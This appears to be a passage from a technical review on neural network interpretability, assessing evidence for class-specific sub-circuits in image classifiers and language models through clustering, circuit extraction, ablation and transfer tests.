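The averages are also hard to compare. If the MNIST figures covered the same pairs of images, about 76% of pairs within a class would have to share a cluster, whereas four equal clusters would give 25%. One cluster would contain most of the class, and the other three would be small. In a VGG-16 trained on ten ImageNet classes, the average similarity was 0.549 within a class, 0.546 within a cluster and 0.331 between clusters. The average over all pairs in a class can't be higher than both the within-cluster and between-cluster averages, so these figures must come from different samples or use different weights.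 They also show no gain in similarity from clustering.

The sample images suggest that some clusters have a simpler explanation than separate strategies. One cluster of fours contains digits that look like nines, so it may group ambiguous images, as GEORGE's clusters often do. One cluster of fives contains slightly slanted digits and may just cover part of a continuous range of slants.

### Relevance vectors and prototypes

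A path records only whether a unit is important. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) uses LRP to calculate how relevant each unit in a layer is for each training image, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of each class. The centre of each Gaussian is a prototype, which the paper treats as a typical way of recognising the class and illustrates with the nearest training image.

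Flamingos are their main example. Photographs taken from different distances and angles can have different prototypes, and one prototype represents flamingos standing in water. For a new image with relevance vector ν, subtracting the prototype's centre μ gives

Δ = ν − μ

A positive entry means a unit contributes more than usual, and a negative entry means it contributes less. One flamingo photograph matched the water prototype but had more relevance on water and less on red colour than usual. The comparison describes how the prediction differs from the usual one, but it doesn't show that flamingos in water need their own units.

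The carton class offers a better candidate for a sub-circuit. Dreyer and colleagues found a group of training images with cats inside cartons, for which the network used cat features to raise the "carton" logit. When they used more prototypes, this group got its own prototype. Cat features should contribute little to the logit when the carton is empty, so removing them might affect only the images with cats.

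Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance with activations on eight related animal classes from ImageNet. They fitted one prototype to each class and assigned new images to the nearest prototype. In a ResNet-18, this gave the right class for 66.5% of images with relevance vectors and 41.6% with average activations. But the test used whole classes instead of subgroups, which probably favours relevance. Relevance is computed for a particular logit, and each class has its own output weights, so even two identical activation vectors would have different relevance vectors if one was computed for "lion" and the other for "tiger". Subgroups of one class share the same logit, so relevance has no such advantage in separating them.

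Dreyer and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on sub-circuits. They found the prototype nearest to each image, set the units most relevant to that prototype to zero one after another, and measured how far the logit fell. If a class had separate mechanisms, several prototypes should identify the important units of an image better than one. Using more prototypes helped for the first few units removed, but didn't significantly improve the overall score. It also made the prototypes less stable when fitted to different parts of the data. The results for common paths on MNIST were similar, with four paths per class doing little better than one of the same size.

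*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) uses learned directions instead of single units. It breaks a class's activations down into a small number of "concepts" and estimates how important each one is for each image. A "strategic cluster graph" then shows groups of images for which similar concepts matter. For espresso, the strategies include foam, latte art, the cup's handle and, most commonly, the coffee in the cup. For zucchini, they include slices, stacked zucchini, the flower and the spotted skin.

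These strategies do not necessarily divide a class into separate groups, since one photograph can show foam, coffee and a handle at once. Several concepts may then contribute to the same logit, in proportions that vary between images. The graph is therefore useful for forming hypotheses about subgroups, but it is a poor way to count mechanisms. *Class Introspection* (2021) has the narrower aim of finding unlabelled subclasses from differences between a classifier's explanations of individual inputs.

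### Different causes for the same unit

The same question arises for a single unit inside the network. A unit may respond to two kinds of image because it detects something they share, or because a different set of earlier units activates it for each kind. The added unit S = ReLU(P + X) is an example of the second case, because P activates it for plain sevens and X activates it for crossed sevens.

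Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split units that respond to unrelated things. They take the 100 images that activate a unit most and calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

Here A is the activation of the unit under study, Aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, and the last factor is the gradient. They cluster the resulting vectors with k-means, usually into two groups, and treat each group as a separate "virtual" unit. For S, the vectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the method would recover P and X.

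Dreyer and colleagues applied this method to units in the layer before the logits in three ResNets trained on ImageNet. One unit of a ResNet-50 responded to both printed letters and orcas, and the method separated the two. A few hundred of the 2,048 units in that layer seemed to combine clearly different things. To measure similarity, the researchers cropped each image to the part that activated the unit and compared the crops using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Clustering contributions produced groups of more similar crops than clustering activations did.

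For example, one unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats. Those objects change the activations of other units, so clustering the activations can separate the images by object. Clustering the contributions to this unit avoids this because the objects contribute little to it.

Another unit seems to respond to triangular shapes and is active for toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP places the windmills and the dogs in separate groups because they look different, but the unit may be responding to the same feature in both. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that this raises doubts about visual similarity as a standard. They did not remove the contributing units to test whether each group depends on its own set. In research on classes, too, two groups that people can easily tell apart may share a mechanism.

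*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to features of language models. Its method, CircuitLens, examines 100 texts that activate a feature to different degrees. For each text, it records the set of earlier features and attention heads that contributed most. It discards contributors that appear in very few texts, calculates the Jaccard similarity between the remaining sets, and clusters the texts with DBSCAN, a relative of HDBSCAN. It is possible for a feature to have only one cluster.

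The number of clusters per feature depended strongly on the layer. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 clusters in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Golimblevskaia and colleagues write that inspection of examples suggests the clusters capture both main circuits and sub-circuits. Different clusters can therefore share contributors. For example, if one group of texts depends on components a, b, c, d and e, and another on a, b, c, f and g, they share three of seven components, which gives a similarity of about 0.43. The clustering may still separate them.

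More clusters don't always mean more functions. One feature in layer 12 has several clusters, but in all of them it responds to something the text has already mentioned or marks with a word such as "this" or "former", so the clusters may be variants of one function. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that better settings could make the clusters more general, so the averages are not a count of sub-circuits.

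### What contribution scores leave uncertain

All these methods treat a contribution score as a measure of what drives the output, but different methods can give the same unit different scores. An example is V's contribution to the logit of a crossed seven in network C, where V and U are both 1, Q is off and R is on. Multiplying V's activation by the gradient gives 1. Integrated gradients, with V and U rising together from 0 to 1, gives 0.5, because R is off for the first half of the path. Ablating V changes nothing, because the image then passes through Q.

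None of the three numbers is simply wrong, because V determines which branch processes the image, but the network can recognise a seven without it. A researcher who clustered the gradient scores would correctly suspect that the network processes the two kinds of seven differently, but only ablation would show that it can recognise crossed sevens without V.

The choice of score also changes the clusters in real networks. In the test with eight animal classes, Dreyer and colleagues compared several attribution methods on EfficientNet, a convolutional network. The relevance vectors led to the right class for 71.3% of images with one version of LRP, for 50.2% with another, and for 50.8% with the input multiplied by the gradient.

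## Circuits extracted from image classifiers

The third premise is that the network uses different components for different groups. Contribution scores can suggest which components these are, but comparing mechanisms requires knowing which connections the network needs for each group. The direct test is to extract a circuit for each group and compare the circuits. To interpret the comparison, a researcher also has to know how much circuits differ when they are extracted from different inputs in the same group.

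### Twenty circuits for one class

Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits from image transformers for ten ImageNet classes, including tench, church and golf ball. They extracted 20 circuits for each class, using a different random set of 128 photographs for each circuit.

Their method relies on how transformers pass on information. Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components read that sum. A researcher can therefore change what one component contributes to another without changing anything else. The input to component v becomes

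input(v) = Σ_u [k_uv r_u(x) + (1 − k_uv) r_u(x̃)]

where r_u(x) is what component u adds on the original photograph and r_u(x̃) is what it adds on the corrupted copy, which lacks the object. The value k_uv is 1 if the circuit keeps the connection from u to v, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose v receives 5 from an attention head and 2 from an MLP block on the photograph, and 1 and 2 on the copy. Its normal input is 7. Cutting the connection from the head lowers this to 3, while cutting the one from the MLP block leaves it at 7, so the method would discard the second connection.

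This design misses some sub-circuits. The corrupted copy keeps the original background, so the method leaves out any connection that responds only to the background, because its value is the same on both images. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits that recognise the object. But if a network had a special branch for flamingos in water that responded to the water, the method would miss it. To save time, they also treat all the attention heads in a layer as a single receiver, so the circuit can't show that two heads in the same layer receive different information.

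The extraction method also strongly affects the size of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues compared their method with faster ones that estimate the effect of each cut from gradients. The best of these needed about ten times as many connections to reach a similar accuracy.

Two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of J share 2J / (1 + J) of their connections, which here is 75% to 89%. This is far more than chance would produce, since two random circuits that each contain a fraction q of all connections have an expected similarity of about q / (2 − q), or 0.05 when q is 10%.

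Much of the overlap comes from a stable set of connections. Żukowska and colleagues report that 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. This figure presumably counts only connections selected in at least one run. Connections leading out of attention heads were much less stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

Classes with similar meanings had similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with the circuit for "revolver", which was closest to those for "rifle" and "assault rifle". This suggests that the comparison reflects something real about the network, at least for differences as large as that between a dog and a gun.

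### Why the circuits differ between runs

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation within a class to redundancy: several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. They also point out that the extraction is partly random, and a small difference in which connections it keeps can lead to larger differences later. A third possibility is that the class has subgroups with their own branches, and each random sample contains a different mix of subgroups.

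An invented example shows that the average similarity can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose first that all sevens share one mechanism, which contains 70 essential connections and 20 pairs of interchangeable ones. Each run keeps the essential connections and one randomly chosen member of each pair. Two runs share about 80 of the 100 connections that appear in either, so their similarity is about 0.8.

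Now suppose that all sevens share a core of 60 connections and that crossed sevens also need a branch of 40. Suppose also that the branch passes the cut-off only when the sample contains enough crossed sevens, which happens in half of the runs. Half of all pairs of runs will then agree completely and the other half will share 60 connections out of 100, so the average similarity is again 0.8.

The effect of sample size also fits both accounts. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the extraction with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 photographs, and the circuits became steadily more similar as the sample grew. Larger samples average out noise, but they also make the mix of subgroups more consistent from one sample to the next. If 10% of sevens have a crossbar, a sample of eight has a 43% chance of containing no crossbarred sevens, while for a sample of 128 the chance is about one in 700,000.

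A researcher could separate the explanations by extracting circuits under four conditions, always with the same number of images and circuits of the same size:

- Run the extraction twice on the same images. Any difference comes from the algorithm.
- Use different images from the same subgroup, such as two sets of plain sevens. Any further difference comes from ordinary variation between images.
- Use one set of plain sevens and one of crossed sevens. If their circuits are no less similar than those from two sets of plain sevens or two sets of crossed ones, the comparison gives no evidence of separate branches.
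- Shuffle the subgroup labels and repeat the comparison many times, to see how large a gap random groupings produce.

Suppose circuits from the same subgroup have a similarity of 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 between the circuits for plain and crossed sevens would then suggest noise or redundancy, while 0.4 would suggest a difference between the subgroups. The researcher would still have to ablate the connections found only in one subgroup's circuits and test the network on both subgroups, because circuits with different structures can compute the same thing.

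The existing runs could also help distinguish the three explanations. If a branch for crossed sevens causes the variation, its connections should enter and leave the circuit together, and appear more often when the sample contains more crossed sevens. Żukowska and colleagues did not divide their photographs by subgroup, so their results are compatible with all three.

They did compare pairs of classes in a similar way. For each pair, they extracted circuits from an equal mixture of the two classes and checked which connections also occurred in the circuits for each class alone. Most occurred in both, which they interpret as reuse of the same pathways. However, they counted a connection as belonging to a class if it appeared in any of that class's runs. A connection with a 10% chance of appearing in each run would have an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. Combining runs in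 this way therefore exaggerates how much two classes share, and would do the same for two subgroups.

### Removing the effect of written words

Another experiment by Żukowska and colleagues comes closer to the definition of a sub-circuit. It uses OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. If someone writes "espresso" across a photograph of a dog, the network may label the photograph "espresso", so the same label can result from a picture of the object or from its written name.

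To find the connections responsible for the effect of text in an image, the researchers used a photograph with a word added as the original and the same photograph without the word as the corrupted copy. For each component in the resulting circuit, they calculated the average direction in which adding a word changed its output. They then subtracted that direction from the component's output on new images, a technique called steering.

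The table gives averages over 13 words. "Attack success" is the share of images that the network labels with the written word, and the right-hand columns show accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Position of the text | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
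| Along the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose a steering strength that reduced attack success by 90%, so that reduction is less informative than it looks. The important result is that accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly, at least for the first two kinds of text. When they steered along the same number of connections from outside the circuit, attack success fell only once accuracy was already deteriorating badly. The network's response to written words therefore seems partly separable from its recognition of pictures.

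This does not show that the class "espresso" has two sub-circuits. The accuracy is an average over 1,000 classes, so it would have fallen by only about 0.1 percentage points even if steering had left the network unable to recognise any picture of an espresso. Steering removes a direction from a component's output but leaves the component in place, so the same attention head could handle both words and pictures. The reverse experiment, which would disable recognition of pictured espressos and check whether the written word still worked, is also missing.

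### Pictures, words and mixed icons

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, examined the same contrast without trying to mislead the network. They studied how CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, recognise abstract concepts in icons. They hypothesised that the networks rely on concrete cues, such as fire in an icon for "angry".

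About 270,000 icons for 1,355 concepts were sorted into three groups: those that depict the concept only through pictures, those that consist mainly of its written name, and those that contain both. An icon in the last group might combine the word "NEWS" with a microphone and a globe.

The method for finding the circuits replaces each MLP block with a transcoder, which uses dictionary learning to approximate the block's output. It then works backwards from the concept's logit, multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient and keeping the positive contributions. This produces a separate circuit for each icon. The table shows the number of features per circuit in CLIP, for 1,000 icons of each kind.

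| Icon | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 148.8 | 126 | 16–603 |
| Written word | 161.7 | 138 | 19–625 |
| Both | 176.1 | 148 | 28–643 |

The differences between the means are small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 100. The groups may also contain different concepts, because Ding and colleagues selected 100 concepts separately for each kind of icon.

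The circuit sizes make it less likely that pictures and words use completely separate sets of features and that a mixed icon activates both. If that were the case, a mixed icon's circuit should contain about 149 + 162 = 311 features, but the average is 176. Either the two routes share most of their features, or the network relies mainly on one of them when both are available. Comparing the circuits feature by feature would help to decide, since two circuits of equal size can overlap completely or not at all.

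Ding and colleagues looked for different routes by clustering the paths that lead from the image to the logit. They described each path by the kinds of features along it: perceptual (colours and shapes), object, abstract or textual. Among the icons of written words, they found an isolated cluster of paths that begin with perceptual features and end with textual ones. They conclude that CLIP uses a different strategy for images containing text.

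How they named the features may account for part of this difference. They labelled each feature with words whose presence in the icons correlated with its activation, then discarded any words that did not apply to the icon at hand. The same feature could therefore receive an object label in a picture of a microphone and a textual label in an icon that contains only writing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the textual paths were much weaker in DINOv2, which was given the same icons. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, so recognising written words was more useful in its training.

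Ding and colleagues tried grouping the paths into 2 to 28 clusters, but none of three standard criteria gave a clear and consistent optimum. They chose 20 because it was convenient to inspect, and they suggest that the paths form a relatively continuous space. The isolated textual cluster is therefore better evidence of a distinct route than the total number of clusters is.

To test causation, they added random noise to the features on the paths that contributed most. At the strongest noise level, disturbing a small part of the circuit reduced the probability of the correct concept by a factor of about 4, and disturbing most of it reduced the probability by a factor of about 30. The same noise in an equal number of random features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1%. This is strong evidence that the selected features matter more than arbitrary ones, but about 95% of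 features are inactive on a typical icon, so most random features would have had little relevance to that icon. Active features from outside the circuit would have made a stricter comparison.

The circuits were not sufficient by themselves. When Ding and colleagues kept only a circuit's features, the logit was no higher than when they kept a random set of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the features outside the circuit brought back about 50% of the logit, and 4% brought back 98%. With a random set in place of the circuit, the logit stayed low however many outside features they restored. They therefore describe the circuit as a necessary backbone that needs a small complement.

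That complement may be large. If the percentages refer to all 589,824 transcoder features, 4% is about 23,600, compared with an average of 162 in a circuit. The complement would then include most of the features active on a typical icon, and the circuits would leave out a large part of the computation, including parts that pictures and words may share.

These experiments test whether each icon depends on its own circuit, but not whether pictures and words depend on different circuits. A researcher could test that by disturbing the features on one concept's textual paths and measuring the logit for both picture and written icons, then doing the same with the picture paths. If each intervention lowered the logit only for its own kind of icon, the concept would have two sub-circuits.

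### Training a network to be modular

A different approach is to ask whether the units of a network fall into groups that hardly interact. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured this from the weights. They divided the input and output units of a layer into the same number of clusters and defined the layer's clusterability as

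C = Σ W_ij² [i and j in the same cluster] / Σ W_ij²

where W_ij is the weight between input unit i and output unit j. The measure is 1 if no weight crosses between clusters, and about 1/k for a random division into k clusters. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with weights of 3 within each cluster and 1 between clusters. Then C = (9 + 9) / (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9.

In a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, the best of their clustering methods reached only about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. They call such clusters highly enmeshed. A better division could exist, because there were far too many to try them all.

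An enmeshed layer can still contain sub-circuits. In the toy network A, units P and X each receive input from the top bar, the stem and the crossbar, with weights of 1 or −1. If P and X are in different clusters, half of the squared weights lie within a cluster, whichever clusters the three inputs are in. Clusterability is therefore 0.5, no better than chance, even though ablating P or X affects only one kind of 7. Clusterability doesn't reflect these sub-circuits because it measures how separate the weights are, not whether ablation has the separate effects that a sub-circuit requires.

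Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be modular by changing the loss to

L = cross-entropy − λC

so that a larger C lowers the loss. The coefficient λ sets how much modularity counts. The paper gives it as 40 in one place and 20 in another, but reports that the results were stable across various values. An earlier version of the work, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, calls the added term "enmeshment loss". There, networks trained for one epoch in the usual way and ten more with the new loss reached a clusterability of 0.99 while performing about as well as the originals.

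The networks were small. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had a 16-channel convolutional layer followed by two hidden layers of 64 units. The new loss divided the units into four clusters of equal size. The researchers then tested each cluster for sufficiency and necessity, setting the ablated units to zero.

On CIFAR-10, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for "deer" and another for "truck". On MNIST, clusters also contained nearly complete circuits for particular digits. The modular CIFAR-10 network reportedly has above 95% accuracy for every class, but it has a single convolutional layer, so it could probably reach that only on its training images. The results may therefore reflect how the network stores those images more than how it recognises new ones.

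Modular training also made the class circuits smaller. The researchers pruned each network until only the connections needed for one class remained. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's. On MNIST, the reported differences average about 38% and range from 8% to 68% across digits.

These clusters specialise in classes, and the experiments did not measure subgroups. If one cluster is sufficient and necessary for recognising nearly all deer, different kinds of deer do not depend on different clusters. They could still depend on different units within that cluster, which has 16 units per hidden layer. The same interventions would directly test whether subgroups are handled separately if the researchers reported accuracy for plain and crossed sevens separately. But even a clear division would only show that a network can separate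 the two when the loss rewards separation.

### Giving each group its own subnetwork

Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026), in *Routing the Lottery*, went further and assigned a subnetwork to each group of inputs in advance. They started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. They thought that different kinds of input might benefit from different subnetworks, whereas most methods look for a single one for all inputs.

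Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the training data into groups, using labels or a clustering algorithm.
2. Starting from the same initial weights each time, train the network briefly on one group.
3. Remove a fraction of the smallest weights, record which weights remain in a mask for that group, and reset them to their initial values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every group until each mask is sparse enough.
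5. Train all the subnetworks together, with each group updating only the weights in its own mask. Weights that belong to several masks are shared.

On CIFAR-10, giving each class its own mask produced higher balanced accuracy than using one mask for all classes or pruning a separate network for each class, at all three sparsity levels tested. It also used up to ten times fewer parameters than the separate networks. On CIFAR-100, the researchers grouped the 100 classes into eight clusters by the meaning of their names. Neither experiment divided any class into smaller groups.

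The closest parallel to subgroups is an experiment on removing noise from speech. The recordings had indoor, outdoor or traffic noise, and a separate mask selected a subnetwork for each setting. These subnetworks removed noise better than a single shared one. This suggests that separate but overlapping mechanisms can be useful when one task covers different kinds of input.

This work doesn't show that an ordinary network would develop specialised subnetworks. The researchers chose the groups and trained each subnetwork on its own group's data, and information such as the label or the recording environment selects the mask when the network is used. They describe the CIFAR-10 experiment as an idealised case that gives an upper limit on the benefits of specialisation. Masks trained separately on plain and crossed sevens would almost certainly differ, but so would masks trained on two random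 halves of the plain sevens.

### Retraining the last layer

Researchers can also leave the trained units as they are and replace only the last layer. In a network trained on coloured digits, for example, they could train one new layer to predict the digit and another to predict the colour. An L1 penalty on the absolute size of the new weights pushes most of them to zero. If each layer then uses only a few units, and the digit units differ from the colour units, the network may process digit and colour separately, but this result alone does not prove it.

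But the new layer shows what a researcher can read from the units, and the original layer may have used them differently. Suppose two units have activations H and 2H, and the original layer gives them weights of 1 and 0, so the logit is H. To reproduce that logit, the new layer could give the first unit a weight of 1 or the second a weight of 0.5. The L1 penalty is lower for the smaller weight, so the new layer will use the second unit, even though ablating it in the original network would have no effect on the logit.

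## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

The fourth premise can fail even if the circuits extracted from plain and crossed sevens differ reliably, because removing the connections that differ might impair recognition of both kinds of seven equally, or of neither. The most direct tests of this premise come from language models, where a fixed task, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, corresponds to the class and different kinds of prompt correspond to the subgroups.

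The methods used on text also apply to image classifiers, since researchers extract circuits from image transformers in much the same way, but the results generalise less well. A researcher can state the exact rule for copying a word, and can change the words without changing the rule. Nobody can state such a rule for recognising a flamingo, and the network may need different features for a close-up, where the eyes and beak are visible, than for a distant flock, where they aren't. Finding no specialised circuits for a copying task is therefore only weak evidence about how a network recognises flamingos. The experiments on text are more useful for learning which comparisons between circuits are reliable.

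### Many sufficient circuits for one behaviour

Suppose network D has two identical units, U₁ and U₂. Each computes ReLU(t + s − 1), where t and s again stand for the top bar and the stem, and the logit is U₁ + U₂. Either unit alone gives every seven a positive logit, so {U₁}, {U₂} and {U₁, U₂} are all sufficient circuits. Extracting a circuit from plain sevens might return {U₁}, while extracting one from crossed sevens might return {U₂}. These two circuits would have a Jaccard similarity of 0, although the network treats both kinds of seven identically. With 12 identical units, every non-empty subset would be sufficient, so a single mechanism would have 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 circuits.

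An explanation is identifiable if the criteria for a valid explanation leave only one candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for circuits leave only one. They trained networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. In this network they found 85 circuits that each reproduced its outputs perfectly when run alone.

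They also looked for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations of its units, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. When they repeated the search on other small networks, the median number of readings rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that had to learn several logic functions at once had fewer readings, probably because they had less spare capacity.

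The same problem appeared in a digit classifier. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. The network was too large to search completely, so they searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be joined to the whole of the earlier part to form a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many.

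These counts don't show how different the circuits are. The criterion only requires a circuit to reproduce the network's answers, so two of the 3,209 circuits may differ by one unnecessary connection. The networks are also tiny, although Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

They also ask whether uniqueness matters. It matters for counting sub-circuits, because an extraction method that chooses arbitrarily among thousands of sufficient circuits can easily return different ones for two subgroups that share a mechanism. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour may be satisfied with any circuit that works.

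### The transfer matrix

A better comparison is to test each subgroup's circuit on the other subgroups. The results form a transfer matrix, in which

T_ij = score of the circuit from subgroup i on new inputs from subgroup j

The score can be accuracy or faithfulness. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented accuracies.

| Outcome | Circuit extracted from | Accuracy on plain sevens | Accuracy on crossed sevens |
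|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | plain sevens | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| | crossed sevens | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Interchangeable | plain sevens | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| | crossed sevens | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| One-way transfer | plain sevens | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| | crossed sevens | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Networks A and D give the clearest results. In network A, circuit P works only for plain sevens and circuit X only for crossed sevens. In network D, U₁ and U₂ each work for both subgroups. The result is harder to interpret when the circuit for crossed sevens also works for plain sevens, but not the other way round. That circuit might contain everything that plain sevens need plus a branch of its own, or it might only be larger.

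Successful transfer doesn't rule out sub-circuits. In network C, the circuit for plain sevens (U and Q) also recognises crossed sevens, because they pass through Q once V is ablated. Transfer shows that a circuit can recognise a subgroup, but testing whether the subgroup depends on that circuit requires ablating it in the full network.

### Phantom specialization in a copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a transfer matrix for a copying task. A language model reads five tokens (here, whole words), a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, then has to predict the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from one frequency band, a group of words about equally common in the model's training text. Copying follows the same rule for common and uncommon words, so the bands act as subgroups of a fixed task.

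Each of the four bands had 703 lowercase words, matched for length, and a control condition mixed all four in proportion to how common the words were. For each of these five conditions, they extracted circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three separate sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits in total. They used the ACDC algorithm, which cuts connections much as Żukowska and colleagues' method does, with corrupted prompts in which random words from the same band replace the repeated ones.

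In every model but the smallest, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. The table compares the structure of the circuits with their performance.

| Model size | Jaccard similarity, same band | Jaccard similarity, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
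| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same band are slightly more similar to each other than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in all five models. Word frequency therefore affects which connections ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, circuits for the least common words are larger than those for the most common words. A researcher who compared only structure could conclude that the models have separate circuits for common and uncommon words.

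The different circuits may not be different mechanisms, since the average circuit was nearly as accurate on other bands as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but tests find no reliable corresponding difference in what they do.

Most of the structural difference between the circuits seems to come from the extraction. Only 1% or 2% of the connections that appeared in just one condition were found in all three extractions for that condition, compared with 57% to 82% of the connections that appeared in all five conditions.

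The connections common to all five conditions recovered 67% of the circuits' accuracy in the 160M model, but only 14% in the 1.4B model. This drop need not mean that larger models are more specialised, because connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M. Requiring a connection to appear in every condition is too strict when several connections can do the same job. If the extraction picks U₁ in one condition and U₂ in another, the two circuits have nothing in common.

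Bayat Makou and colleagues also added each band's own connections to the common core and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others. The ratio, which they call transfer efficiency, was 81% in the smallest model and 93% to 97% in the rest. The gains equal the difference between the core and the full circuits, so the added connections probably include everything outside the core. If so, the ratio repeats the transfer matrix result and isn't independent evidence.

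In the 1.4B model, the circuits are interchangeable on average but not in every pairing. Circuits from the two less common bands reached 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the less common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size. Their explanation is plausible because the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models in a second task, where the circuits for less common words were not consistently larger.

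The circuits also kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced ablated activations with zero, and they treat it as a side effect of using values from corrupted prompts. But zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, so an advantage would have been hard to detect there. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, larger than before but not statistically significant. The experiments are therefore better evidence against strong specialisation than against a weak form of it.

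### Swapping activations between inputs

Circuits found by one algorithm might transfer because of a peculiarity of that algorithm. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by working on the full network. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output now matches the first's.

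Bayat Makou and colleagues copied activations at the position where the model predicts the next word. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations in 96% to 99% of cases at the best layer. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

This shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for all the bands, but it may still compute the answer differently for different bands. The best layers were near the end of each network, where the activations may already contain the answer. Network A with the added unit S would pass the same test at S, even though P and X are separate sub-circuits one layer earlier.

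When the researchers converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, the models settled on their final answer later for less common words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). The cause is unclear, but a difference in timing doesn't require a separate circuit.

### Testing connections or whole components

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections the researcher keeps. Suppose a circuit includes 2 of an attention head's 50 outgoing connections. An edge-level test keeps only those 2, while a source-level test keeps all 50 because it keeps every outgoing connection of any head with at least one in the circuit.

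In the copying task, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 12% to 62% in the edge-level test and 51% to 99% in the source-level test. The two tests differed by 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model. A source-level test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect and hide differences between circuits that use the same components but different connections.

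Circuits made of channels can also miss differences in mechanism. In Wang and colleagues' routing paths through image classifiers, an open gate passes a channel's output to every unit that takes it as input. If the network recognised plain and crossed sevens through different connections from the same channels, their paths could be identical.

### A network with two known mechanisms

The test found no specialisation between frequency bands, but it may have been unable to detect specialisation at all. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the network has to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer it memorised for that token during training.

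Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in every layer after the first impaired copying and spared the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. When the researchers applied their usual procedure to these six, circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Each circuit was 99.9% accurate on its own rule but only 58% accurate on the other. Choosing randomly between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

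So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they exist, which makes the result for word frequency more credible. But one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Any difference in how a network recognises plain and crossed sevens is likely to be much smaller, and the procedure could miss it.

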